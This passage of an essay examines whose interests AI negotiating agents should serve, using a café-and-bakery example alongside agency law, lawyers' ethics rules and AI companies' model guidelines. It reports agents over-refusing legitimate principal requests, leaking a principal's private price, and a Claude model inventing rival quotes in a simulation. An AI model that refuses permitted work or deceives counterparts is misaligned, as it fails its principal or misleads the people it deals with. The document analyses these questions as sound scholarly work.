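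People seem to like being asked. Zhu, Thain and colleagues suggest that players in their chip-trading game preferred the Advisor because they valued control enough to accept the extra effort. But the researchers deliberately didn't tell players how well the AI performed, so some may instead have distrusted it.

This design has a weakness for the residents, because Ana profits from saying yes. Her agreement shows that the agent has served her as she wishes, but it doesn't mean the residents agree. If she approves the van without much thought, they are no better off than if the agent had never asked.

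### The case for loyalty within limits

Choosing among these designs means deciding what the agent owes to whom. Someone who thinks it should work for Ana, within limits, might argue as follows:

1. Ana can safely tell her agent what she would pay only if it uses the information for her.
2. Ben can refuse, look for other customers and send an agent of his own, so he doesn't need hers to look after him.
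3. When each side looks after itself, the results are usually good for people in general, provided that nobody deceives the other side or moves costs onto outsiders.
4. So the agent should get Ana as much as it can without doing either of those things.

Developers have to deliberately make an agent loyal to the person it represents, because they train chat models to help whoever is talking to them, and in a negotiation that is the other party. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, give the example of a woman who asks $15,000 for her used car but would accept $12,000. When the buyer asks for her lowest price, an agent that helps him instead of her reveals it. Li works for Pine AI, which sells an agent that disputes people's bills by phone, so the company has an interest in loyal agents.

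Li and Shi tested 13 models on situations like this and on reasonable requests from the principal. Nine failed their principal in less than a fifth of cases. Three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing legitimate requests. Special prompts and further training tended to reduce one kind of failure but increase the other, so a very guarded agent may not be very useful.

It is less clear how hard a loyal agent has to bargain. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes loyalty as maximising the principal's benefit above all else, short of breaking the law. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* counts an agent as loyal if it never binds the principal to terms worse than their limit, and reports the surplus separately. If Ana's agent pays Ben €2,075 when he would have taken €1,500, it is loyal by the benchmark's standard but has overpaid by €575 under the stricter one.

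The claim that one-sided bargaining benefits people in general is a version of the **adversarial-system defence**. Lawyers use this defence to explain why they may argue for a client they believe is guilty. A contest between two committed advocates is supposed to produce better verdicts than two lawyers who each try to be a judge. *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (Heath, 2007) makes a similar argument for markets. We don't want a petrol station owner who is about to cut prices to ask first how they would like it if the station across the street did the same. Competition is unpleasant for the stations, but drivers pay less, and everyone can tell from prices which goods are scarce.

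Heath uses the same reasoning to set limits. In 1994, people across Hungary got lead poisoning because paprika makers were grinding old paint into the spice to improve its colour. Once some firms did this, others had to follow or lose business, and the competition no longer benefited anyone else. Heath therefore permits hard bargaining but not profiting from information gaps, market power or costs that fall on outsiders. On this view, Ana's agent should leave the dawn van alone even if it is legal.

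The defence fits a market with many bakeries much better than a negotiation with one baker. Heath notes that a single buyer and a single seller can settle on any price they both prefer to no deal, and that competition is what pushes prices towards a useful level. That supports getting quotes from other bakeries and asking Ben to match them. It gives far less support to taking advantage of his having no alternative this year to push him down to €1,501 if the going rate is €1,900. Doing that looks more like using market power.

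In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Applbaum (2000) is sceptical that acting on someone else's behalf excuses conduct that would otherwise be wrong. He imagines a country called Badland, where people cheat one another for their own benefit, and a neighbouring country called Roland, where people do the same things as loyal representatives of others. The victims in Roland are no better off, though the people who harm them are proud of their professionalism. If it would be wrong for Ana to lie to Ben, having her agent tell the lie doesn't make it acceptable. Applbaum calls this the problem of hired hands.

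Consent can answer part of the objection, since Ben has chosen to negotiate and can stop. But Applbaum distinguishes between expecting something and consenting to it. In an example that Heath quotes, a person buying a used car may expect the dealer to deceive them about its defects, but that doesn't entitle the dealer to do so. By taking part, Ben plausibly accepts that Ana's agent will push on price. It is hard to argue that he also accepts invented quotes from other bakeries, and the residents haven't accepted anything.

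Applbaum does allow that competition may wrong the losers to some extent and still be permissible because it benefits everyone else, and Heath agrees. This can excuse a negotiating agent only if the contest actually has those benefits. Applbaum asks defenders to explain how the benefits arise and to show that the necessary conditions hold. Two opposing advocates don't balance each other if one side has a much stronger model, and nobody in the contest is arguing for the residents.

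### The case for joint gain

A second view starts from the fact that Ana and Ben need each other to make the deal. If neither has a better claim to the gains, the agent should seek the terms with the largest joint surplus and divide it by a fair rule, such as maximizing the Nash product. Ana can accept this too, because she is sometimes on the weaker side. She may bargain hard with Ben over bread this month and have to negotiate with a large catering client the next. If all agents shared the gains fairly, she would give up some money in one negotiation and recover it in another, and fewer deals would fail.

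That argument works less well for parties who are nearly always on the stronger side. Under fair division, a supermarket chain with thousands of small suppliers would get less from almost every contract, though it could still support fair division on principle.

Supporters of the loyal agent can also point out that pursuing joint gain takes little kindness, since a selfish agent that can adjust the price looks for the same delivery and payment terms as a kind one. The two views disagree mainly about the price and about whether the agent may conceal things to improve it. Supporters of the loyal agent object that the €575 an even split gives Ben could have gone to Ana, who may not have agreed to share it. This is a good reason for the agent to tell her beforehand that it shares gains, but it does little to show that sharing them is wrong.

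Concern for the counterpart can also harm people outside the negotiation. If two bakeries negotiate and each gives the other's profits as much weight as its own, they will want to raise prices together, and the cafés that buy from them will pay more. Competition law forbids such agreements because they benefit the businesses that make them at their customers' expense.

The same problem arises in the café example. If Ben's interests count because the deal affects him, it is hard to see why the residents' interests shouldn't count too. They are in a weaker position than Ben, because he can refuse the deal and they can't. A defender of joint gain could say that Ben has earned a share by contributing to the deal. That explains why he should get part of the €1,150, but not why Ana and Ben may take €500 from residents who contributed nothing and asked for nothing.

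### The case for impartial concern

On the third view, the agent should count everyone the deal affects:

1. A harm matters equally whoever suffers it.
2. The dawn van harms the residents, who haven't agreed to it and can't refuse.
3. Ana can't give her agent a right to harm them that she doesn't have herself.
4. So the agent should give their interests the same weight as hers.

Several works on AI take a position close to this one. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) counts an assistant as misaligned if it serves its user at society's expense, for example by creating negative externalities. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that a system can be transparent and work as designed and still be misaligned if it serves one group at the expense of another. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*,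 argue that neither following human intentions nor being "helpful, honest and harmless" gives a system enough guidance when it deals with several parties. They propose treating alignment as the fair treatment of people's claims.

The arguments in these works don't imply that the agent should weigh everyone's interests equally. Ana can't authorise harm she has no right to cause, which supports a limit on what the agent does for her, but within that limit it could still work for her alone. Full impartiality is also very demanding. An agent that valued a euro equally whether it went to Ana, Ben or another bakery would have no particular reason to get Ana a good price. If it also gave a euro more weight when it went to a poorer person, it might give Ana's bread order to whichever baker most needed the money.

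Another objection is that the agent knows too little about the residents. Ana can tell it roughly what early bread is worth to her, and Ben reveals something about his costs by what he accepts. The agent gets no such information from the residents, and its guess about their sleep could easily be wrong by more than the 20% that would change the decision. Giving full weight to a bad estimate may help them less than a simple rule about delivery hours written by someone who has talked to them.

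But ignorance isn't a good reason to use zero, which is also an estimate. The agent could look at a map, see flats above the shops and ask Ana about them. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) argues that developers owe duties to everyone their products affect, and mentions that if agents are much faster at getting concert tickets or apartment leases, people without agents may miss out. The developer can foresee that there will be such people even if no agent involved knows who they are.

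The most serious objection is that a considerate agent imposes its values, or its provider's, on the person it works for. *AI Agents and the Law* argues that an agent is disloyal when it denies its principal a benefit because of the developer's own idea of harmlessness. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes a related rule for human agents, who may not use gaps in their instructions to favour a third party without the principal's consent. Ana didn't mention the residents, so an agent that chose 08:00 for their sake without telling her would have used such a gap. Under an even split, she would be €200 a month worse off and might never learn why.

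This charge is strong against a hidden weight, but much weaker if the agent tells Ana from the start that it won't arrange deliveries that wake people up. She can then hire another agent, argue for an exception or arrange the delivery herself, as she could if a human negotiator refused. The agent has declined to help with one thing, as every agent with limits sometimes does, but it hasn't changed what she values or spent her money without telling her. A provider could abuse this freedom by adding limits that reflect its own tastes or commercial interests, so the reason for each limit matters, as well as whether it is disclosed. A limit that protects people who can't refuse the deal is much better justified than one that saves Ben from a low price he can turn down.

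### Why principals may choose harsher agents

Even if Ana would like a considerate agent, she has to think about what kind of agent Ben will send. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described how a negotiator can make a refusal to compromise believable. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. A seller who knows this won't believe the buyer's claim that $16,000 is the limit. But if the buyer makes a binding bet with somebody else that loses them $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000, paying more would leave them worse off than not buying. A seller who sees the bet and would rather sell at $16,000 than not sell has to accept that price.

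Schelling describes two ways a principal can use an agent to make a commitment credible. The principal can give the agent instructions that are hard to change and let the other side see them, or use an agent with different incentives. For example, an insurance company can threaten to sue over a car accident more convincingly than a driver can, because the insurer has to protect its reputation in later cases. Economists call it **strategic delegation** when a principal chooses an agent whose goals differ from their own because of how the other side will respond.

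Ana might therefore prefer an agent that cares less about Ben than she does. Suppose each side can send an agent that splits the €1,150 evenly but will accept less, or one that insists on 90%. With Ana's surplus first, the results are:

| | Ben's agent is flexible | Ben's agent insists on 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent is flexible | 575 / 575 | 115 / 1,035 |
| Ana's agent insists on 90% | 1,035 / 115 | 0 / 0 |

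An insistent agent does best against a considerate one, but two insistent agents make no deal. If many people negotiate over gains of this size, sometimes buying and sometimes selling, and keep switching to whichever kind of agent is earning more, about 80% of the agents end up insistent. Both kinds then earn 207 on average instead of 575, and 64% of negotiations fail. Considerate agents don't disappear, because a deal needs at least one agent willing to give way, but they often get the worse share.

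*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) studies strategic delegation among competing firms whose owners write contracts for their managers. When firms compete by choosing how much to produce, each owner rewards the manager for producing more than would maximise profit. A rival who expects the extra output produces less.

Suppose two bakeries sell rolls, and their profit per roll, in cents, is 12 minus the number of rolls they sell between them each week, in thousands. If both managers maximise profit, each bakery sells 4,000 rolls and earns €160. If one owner can visibly commit the manager to selling 6,000 by rewarding sales, the other bakery's best response is to sell 3,000, and they earn €180 and €90. If both owners reward sales, each bakery sells 4,800 and earns about €115, less than if neither had done so. But customers get more rolls at lower prices, so tougher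 agents can benefit people outside the negotiation.

The distortion can also reverse. When firms sell somewhat different products and compete on price, Fershtman and Judd found that owners pay managers less than the marginal profit. A manager with less interest in winning sales keeps prices higher, which encourages the rival to do the same. The owners benefit from softer managers, and customers pay more. Competition between principals therefore favours agents that get a useful reaction from the other side, and those agents aren't always harsh.

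Some principals give the other side's interests a negative weight. *Organizational design* (2010) notes that pay schemes for managers often do this with rivals' profits. In the agent's objective, this means setting a below zero. At a = −0.5, an agent would reject a clause that gave Ana €100 and Ben €250, because it would score the clause at 100 − 125 = −25. Ana almost certainly wouldn't want an agent to negotiate with her baker this way, but a developer could produce this behavior by accident by rewarding the agent for beating its counterpart.

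*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models what happens to considerate agents over time. People meet at random, and each either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 3 each, and two cheaters get 1 each. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Some people are selfish. Others are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation enough to cooperate if they expect the other person to do the same. Nobody can see which kind of person they have met.

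With these payoffs, conditional cooperators can cooperate without help only if they make up at least half the population. Ao and Wu then let everyone choose between an ordinary AI agent and a "moral AI" that can only cooperate, and the other side can see which one they chose. Cooperation now becomes possible when conditional cooperators make up just over a sixth of the population, because someone who sees the moral AI knows that it won't cheat. Selfish people also know this and take advantage of the moral AI.

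If 40% of people are conditional cooperators, for example, 70% of them use the moral AI. Conditional cooperators earn 1.31 on average and selfish people earn 2.12. Everyone would have earned 1 without AI, so both groups gain at first, but the selfish gain more. Ao and Wu assume that the more profitable preferences spread. The share of conditional cooperators then falls towards a sixth, and use of the moral AI falls to zero.

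The result is a useful warning, but it depends on people's characters changing because other people earn more. That change would be slow, if it happened at all. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) leaves open which AI preferences evolutionary forces will favour. A more immediate risk is that Ana switches to another agent the same afternoon she reads that other cafés are getting cheaper bread.

### What could keep considerate agents in use

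Ana and Ben meet every month, so how her agent treats Ben now can affect what she gains later. If the agent shares the gains evenly, she gets €575 each time. If it takes €1,149 once and Ben then leaves, she gets nothing more from him. Sharing evenly pays better if the relationship has at least a 50% chance of continuing from each month to the next.

But Ben has to be willing to leave, even though the hotel would pay him €1 less than Ana's squeezed price. He would be leaving out of pride or to teach her a lesson, as people do. In the trading game of *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), human players seemed to follow unwritten rules of fairness, and programs that maximised their surplus had many offers rejected. According to the paper, such rejections could be damaging where people deal repeatedly or care about reputation. If Ben uses an agent that accepts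 any gain, however small, he loses the protection his pride gave him.

Reputation can reward both hard bargaining and fairness. Schelling's insurer carries out its threats because of its reputation, and a union that negotiates with many employers can say that a concession to one would weaken it with all the others. Similarly, if thousands of suppliers learn that a widely used AI agent never improves its final offer, they may stop asking for a better one, or avoid the agent if they can easily sell to someone else. A reputation for fairness is therefore most valuable when counterparts have other options and least valuable when they are desperate.

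A considerate agent can also make its consideration conditional on fair treatment. In the game with the €1,150, suppose the fair agents refuse anything below 40%. An agent that insists on 90% then gets no deal from anyone, so nobody has a reason to send one. The threat works only if the other side believes the fair agent will refuse, even though it gives up €115 each time. This is the kind of commitment Schelling described, used here to protect fair division. However, two honest agents may disagree about the size of the joint surplus, and each may reject an offer that it wrongly judges unfair.

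Ao and Wu find something similar when they let people refuse to deal with each other. In one possible outcome, everyone chooses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who lacks it. Selfish people join in because nobody would cooperate with them otherwise, and they no longer earn more than the others. However, the model also allows outcomes in which selfish people keep their advantage, so a right to refuse does not guarantee the good result. Since negotiators can normally walk away, this version is closer to Ana and Ben's situation than the one where everybody has to play.

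Software might make conditional cooperation more precise. Ao and Wu cite 2004 work by Moshe Tennenholtz in which players submit programs that can read each other's code. A program can then limit its cooperation to programs that will cooperate in return, even if they meet only once. Language models are much harder to read than a short program. The Agent2Agent Protocol, a standard for communication between agents, has each agent publish a card with its provider, version and capabilities. But the card doesn't certify how the agent will behave, and a model's name reveals little about the private instructions its principal has given it.

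These remedies mostly protect Ben. The residents don't negotiate with Ana's agent, so they can't refuse it, check its instructions or offer it cooperation in return. Ana may care about her reputation with them because some of them buy her coffee, but the owner of a warehouse supplied at night would have no such reason to care. Competition makes the residents' position worse. If the café across the road gets bread at dawn, Ana loses commuters by taking later deliveries to spare her neighbours.

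A rule that applied to every café's agent would reduce that loss, because no competitor would have early bread either. Heath favours this general approach, thinking that people who want better results from markets pay too much attention to making participants less greedy and too little to the rules they compete under. Such rules also have to cover participants who would not restrain themselves voluntarily. *What's the Point of Efficiency on Heath's Market Failures Approach* objects that even if managers never exploited a market failure, there would be no reason to expect efficient markets while other participants still did. Similarly, if only some providers forbid dawn deliveries, a principal who wants one can choose an agent from another provider.

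What a common rule requires also matters. If all agents had to avoid harming outsiders, Ana wouldn't fall behind by doing so. But a rule requiring all agents to be gentle with their counterparts could let competing bakeries stop undercutting each other and say they were following the rules.

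## What law, professional ethics and AI companies' rules require

If Ana had hired a lawyer or a broker to renegotiate her bread contract, existing rules would have defined many of that person's duties to her and a few to Ben. Most of these rules don't apply to software, but the companies that train AI agents have begun to borrow from them. The examples here are mainly American because American rules are unusually explicit about negotiation. The details would differ for Ana and Ben, who trade in euros.

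### The duty of loyalty

In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under that person's control. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American court decisions on agency, an agent has to act "loyally for the principal's benefit" in everything connected with the job. This is a **fiduciary duty**, a duty to put someone else's interests ahead of your own.

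Most of the detailed rules deal with agents tempted to serve themselves. Unless Ana knows and consents, her agent may not take a commission from Ben, buy the bread from a bakery it owns, or use her private information for other purposes. If the agent also acts for Ben, it has to tell both of them. The agent must also stay within the authority Ana gave it and pass on information she would want.

The agent's duty of loyalty to Ana doesn't extend to breaking the law for her. A human agent who defrauds Ben on Ana's orders is personally liable to him, and so is Ana. Beyond that, the agent owes Ben very little. In the objective, agency law sets a and b close to zero and protects other people through side constraints. The agent can still be generous to Ben if Ana would want that, because agents have to interpret their instructions according to what they reasonably believe the principal wants.

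Countries differ on what negotiators owe each other. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected a general duty to negotiate in good faith as "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties". Under German law, people negotiating a contract must show some regard for each other's interests, and anyone who wrongly leads the other side to count on a contract may have to pay that side's wasted costs. Neither approach requires negotiators to offer a good price.

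### What lawyers may say in a negotiation

American states adapt the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct into binding rules for lawyers. Under Rule 4.1, a lawyer may not knowingly make "a false statement of material fact or law to a third person", which here means Ben. Lawyers generally have no duty to volunteer facts that would help the other side, but a misleading half-truth can count as a false statement.

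The official comment on the rule allows for bluffing, on the grounds that by convention people don't ordinarily take estimates of price or value, or a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement, as statements of material fact. So Ana's lawyer could tell Ben that his bread isn't worth €2,000, which is **puffery**, or sales talk. The lawyer could probably also say that Ana won't pay more than €1,900 when she would pay €2,200.

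Broadly, lawyers may mislead the other side about what their client wants, but not about other facts. The association's ethics committee gave examples in 2006. A claimant who would accept $150 may insist on $200, but an employer's lawyer may not tell a union that a benefit would cost $100 per employee knowing it would cost $20.

An invented offer from a rival is a false claim about the world, and people who aren't lawyers can face legal consequences for it too. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord who had obtained a higher rent by making up a competing offer.

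Silence is much safer for the negotiator, even when it is terrible for the other side. In the Minnesota case *Spaulding v. Zimmerman* (1962), a doctor hired by the defence examined a young man injured in a car crash and found a life-threatening aneurysm that his own doctors had missed. The defence lawyers said nothing and settled his claim for $6,500. The court later upheld a decision to cancel the settlement, largely because he had been a minor and a judge had approved it without knowing about the aneurysm. It didn't find that the lawyers had a duty to tell him during the negotiations.

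Rule 4.4, on respect for third persons, also bars lawyers from using means with "no substantial purpose other than to embarrass, delay, or burden" someone. The 05:00 van easily passes this test, since its purpose is to get bread to the café early. The rule also requires lawyers who receive a document evidently sent by mistake to notify the sender. If Ben accidentally emailed Ana's lawyer his cost sheet, the lawyer would have to tell him, but the rule doesn't settle whether the lawyer could still use it.

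The Model Rules protect the residents even less. The rules permit a lawyer to raise moral considerations with a client, to withdraw from work the lawyer finds repugnant, and to reveal a confidence to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. They do not require any of these, so a lawyer who ignores the residents' sleep breaks none of them.

A 1980 draft would have required lawyers to be fair to the other participants in a negotiation, but the final rules of 1983 left this out. The law professor James J. White objected at the time that a negotiator's job involves misleading the other side about how far the negotiator will go, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to be fair and truthful.

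### Whether a role can excuse a bluff

Under the comment on Rule 4.1, lawyers don't have to answer for claims like the one about €1,900, but that doesn't make the claim true. A lawyer might argue that bluffing is a move within the practice of negotiation and so isn't a lie, much as a punch in a boxing match isn't an assault. Applbaum, who doubts that acting for someone else excuses what would otherwise be wrong, discusses this kind of defence in a chapter called "Are Lawyers Liars?".

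Applbaum replies that a role can add a new description of an act without removing the old one. The boxer has still hit someone in the head, and that is acceptable because the other boxer agreed to it, whatever the sport calls it. Likewise, a lawyer who says €1,900 is still trying to make Ben believe something false, and needs a justification that would make sense to Ben.

Applbaum's extreme case is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served Louis XVI and then beheaded him for the Revolution. Sanson could defend himself much as a lawyer would, by pointing to the value of a professional who does the job whoever is in charge. If faithfully performing a role were enough to justify what he did, it would be hard to criticise him for any of the people he killed.

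The best defense of bluffing is that everyone expects it, so nobody is deceived. This is somewhat persuasive between two experienced lawyers, although a bluff that nobody could believe would be pointless. It is much less persuasive for AI agents. Ben may know that lawyers bluff and still expect a computer program to answer a factual question correctly, as his accounting software does. The comment relies on "generally accepted conventions in negotiation", and people haven't had time to develop such conventions for talking to software.

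### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes the character and conduct the company wants Claude to have. It uses "principal" more broadly than agency law does. According to Anthropic's announcement, Claude's principals are Anthropic itself, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the people who use them. Ana would therefore be only one of three. If she hired her agent through a bread marketplace, the marketplace's instructions would usually take priority over hers, though Anthropic doesn't allow businesses to turn Claude against their users' basic interests. A human agent in that position would have to disclose a conflict of interest.

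Ben isn't a principal in either sense. Claude should treat his instructions as information rather than orders, but should still deal with him decently. The constitution's honesty standard also protects him, since Claude should "basically never lie or actively deceive anyone it interacts with". That standard is stricter than the lawyers' rule because it covers technically true statements meant to mislead.

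One of the professional standards Anthropic lists for Claude, "not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf", covers the residents. Anthropic doesn't forbid every harm, however. It asks Claude to consider how likely, severe and widespread a harm is, whether the people affected have consented, and how directly Claude would cause it. It also holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does unprompted than for what it is told to do.

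These factors conflict in the case of the 05:00 van. The noise is nearly certain, it affects 50 households, and none of them has agreed to it. But each household loses only about €10 a month, and it is Ben's driver who wakes them. An agent that proposed the dawn delivery itself would be more responsible for the harm than one carrying out Ana's explicit request. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect other people. The comparison works well where a code exists, but there may not be one that covers early-morning bread deliveries.

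OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI wrote that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. It argued that if models chose which instructions to obey based on what is good for society, OpenAI would end up adjudicating morality on a very broad scale. OpenAI therefore rejects the impartial agent, at least as a general design.

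On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Of the five values, care most clearly covers Ben and the residents. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it includes attending to the circumstances of "those affected" and following relevant social and professional norms. It isn't obvious which profession's norms a negotiating agent should follow, and if it follows those of lawyers, it may be permitted to bluff as they are.

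Ana can switch off part of this protection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the principle "Control and communicate side effects" moved from the root level, which only OpenAI can change, to the user level, which users can explicitly override. By default, Ana's agent should at least tell her about the noise, but she can tell it to go ahead. Mowshowitz regrets the change but mentions a Claude model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

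The new text also limits what a model may do in Ana's name. A model can point out consequences she has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has made. An agent that follows this would tell Ana about the neighbours rather than quietly keep the van at 08:00 because it expects her to thank it later. Mowshowitz also describes a new note that models shouldn't get around a prohibition by delegating, so the agent couldn't have another program do what it may not do itself.

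### Ben asks about other offers

Suppose Ben asks Ana's agent whether it has a better offer. It doesn't, because the other bakery would leave Ana €200 a month worse off than her current contract. The table shows how the rules would apply to some possible replies, assuming that OpenAI's honesty value covers what a model tells the other side.

| Reply to Ben | Lawyer under the Model Rules | Claude under Anthropic's constitution | GPT under OpenAI's Model Spec |
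|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, another bakery wants €1,800." | Forbidden | Forbidden | Conflicts with honesty |
| "Ana won't pay more than €1,900." | Usually allowed | Forbidden | Conflicts with honesty, but professional norms may allow it |
| "€2,000 is a lot for bread." | Allowed | Allowed if sincere | Allowed if sincere |
| "I don't discuss other offers." | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| "No, yours is the best we have." | Needs Ana's permission | Should have Ana's permission | Should have Ana's permission |

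Newsroom America summarises OpenAI's honesty value as being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about, which would rule out an invented offer no matter who hears it. The previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), was narrower because its rule against lying concerned misleading the user, and Ben isn't the user.

The last reply is honest, but it gives away information that Ana would probably want to keep private. OpenAI's new guidance on context deals with a similar problem. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes an example in which a user asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. ChatGPT should leave out the pregnancy that the user mentioned in another conversation.

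The agent can compromise by refusing to answer, but its refusal may reveal that Ana has no better offer. If Ben knows that the agent never lies and would mention a better offer if Ana had one, he can guess from the refusal that she doesn't. To prevent this, the agent would have to refuse every time, even when Ana has a better offer and would gain from mentioning it.

So honesty hurts Ana when her position is weak, but it helps her when her position is strong, because Ben can believe her agent when it says that another bakery is cheaper. This only works if the agent is honest, and the companies' documents are weak evidence that it is. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that OpenAI itself writes that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Claude Opus 5 invented rival quotes in the vending-machine simulation, which the first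 row forbids.

### Anthropic's questions to law firms

Anthropic seems to think its own rules leave many questions open. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2026, citing two people familiar with the company's thinking, that Anthropic had approached law firms to learn how lawyers protect a client's interests while also considering whether the outcome is fair. Anthropic declined to comment.

According to 凤凰网's account of the story, Anthropic is studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with one another. It is weighing how often an agent should check back with its user and how wary the agent should be of the AI on the other side. One source said that Anthropic wants its agents to be sceptical but not excessively suspicious.

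The Model Rules would be of little help to Anthropic on fairness, because they give lawyers no general duty to produce a fair outcome. Many lawyers care about fairness anyway, out of conscience or because they will face the same opponents again, and Anthropic could learn more about those habits by talking to law firms than by reading the rules. An AI agent that copies only the formal rules will look after its client and avoid certain lies, but those rules won't make it look after Ben's interests.

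The rules for lawyers offer more guidance on when an agent should check back. A lawyer who receives a settlement offer has to pass it on promptly, unless the client has already indicated that it is acceptable or unacceptable, or has authorised the lawyer to decide. Ana could likewise tell her agent to accept anything under €1,900 on the current delivery and payment terms, reject anything over €2,200, and ask her about the rest. Such instructions work less well for terms nobody has thought of, such as a van arriving at 05:00.

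Colliander notes that Anthropic has considered having users sign a document that resembles a power of attorney. He also reports that Anthropic's researchers compare AI agents with financial professionals. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. AI agents may need similar certification and a test of whether they have understood their clients.

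Somebody would have to choose the pass mark for that test. A 61% match with the user's preferences, as in the book exchange, is fine for a free book but would be alarming in a salary negotiation. A licence also works partly because the holder fears losing it. A model can't be fined or struck off, so the penalty would have to fall on the provider or the user.

### Who has to honour an agent's deal

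Existing law already addresses the basic question of who is bound when AI agents trade on people's behalf. Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions or the resulting terms. On this question, Anthropic went too far when it concluded in April 2026, after Project Deal, that the legal and policy frameworks for such agents don't exist yet. *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*, a trade-press article from the same month, repeats the claim in its headline.

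The *Restatement* treats a program as a tool of the person who uses it, so Ana's AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense. Suppose she sets a limit of €2,200, which Ben doesn't know about, and her agent signs at €2,300. She would probably have to pay the full €2,300, just as if she had typed the wrong number herself. She might have a claim against the provider, but that depends largely on the provider's own terms of service.

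The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which countries can copy into their own law. It attributes a system's actions to the person who uses the system. But one provision stops the other side from relying on an action if they knew, or should have known, that the user couldn't reasonably have expected it. For example, if Ana's agent agreed to pay Ben €23,000 for a month's bread, he couldn't hold her to it.

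Some newer law deals with harm instead of contracts. Since January 2026, under a 2025 law, people and companies sued in California over harm caused by AI they developed, modified or used can't defend themselves by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. They can still use other defences, and whoever sues still has to show that the law protects them from that kind of harm. The change could help Ben if Ana's agent cheated him, or the residents if the noise was bad enough to count as a legal nuisance.

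Deception is harder to fit into the existing law. Fraud generally requires that somebody knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. A human broker who invents a rival bakery knows it doesn't exist, but Ana may have had no idea that her AI agent invented one. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over trades that two programs had made at about 250 times the market price, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known. That approach suits a program with fixed rules, but nobody who trained a language model could have known what it would tell a baker. Ben might still be able to cancel the contract, because in many legal systems even an innocent false statement can be grounds for doing so.

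### Whether providers should owe a duty of loyalty

If the law treats Ana's agent as a tool, only the company behind it can owe her the duty of loyalty. In a related proposal in 2016, the law professor Jack Balkin argued that companies that collect sensitive information about people should be **information fiduciaries**, with duties to their users somewhat like those that doctors and lawyers owe to patients and clients. A provider with such a duty couldn't use what Ana said about her finances to steer her towards a bakery that pays commission.

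Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Their central objection, as *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* summarises it, is that a for-profit platform can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. They also worried that the label would do little except delay tougher, structural regulation of the companies.

Andrew Tuch replied to Khan and Pozen in 2021 that fiduciary law routinely deals with people who owe duties to several others. He also argued that Khan and Pozen confuse a company's duties with those of its managers. The managers owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, but the company itself can owe duties to its customers. A trust company, for example, has shareholders but must put its clients first when it manages their money.

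Tuch seems right that the two duties can coexist in law. Khan and Pozen's practical worry is harder to answer, because a company that profits from exploiting users' information would have to give up much of its business to be loyal to them. So the duty is most realistic for a provider that charges Ana a fee and earns nothing from Ben or from her data. It would be harder to apply if the provider also ran Ben's agent. Human agents can serve both sides if both are told and agree, but Ana and Ben's agreement would mean little if it were buried in terms of service that neither reads.

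Even a perfect duty of this kind would protect only users. It would stop the provider from betraying Ana, and Ben if he was also a customer, but it would not protect the residents.

### The interests each source covers

Local limits on delivery hours would help the residents more than any of the rules above, because the limits would apply regardless of what Ana wants or which agent she uses. The table leaves out general laws like these.

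| Source | Principal | Counterpart | Absent parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency law | Loyalty, confidentiality, obedience to lawful instructions | Protection from fraud, but no right to good terms | No specific protection |
| Model Rules 4.1 and 4.4 | Room to bluff and stay silent | No false statements of material fact, no pointless burdens | Almost nothing in a lawful deal |
| Anthropic's constitution | Help within limits set by Anthropic and the business supplying the agent | Honesty and decency, but no representation | Harm to them counts, without a fixed weight |
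| OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2026) | Faithfulness to intent, privacy | Care, and probably honesty | Care and attention to side effects, partly subject to the user's override |
| Laws on automated contracts | Some protection from obvious errors | A deal they can usually enforce | Nothing |
| Proposed fiduciary duty for providers | Protection from the provider's own interests | Nothing, unless they are also a user | Nothing |

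## Neutral mediators and representatives for absent people

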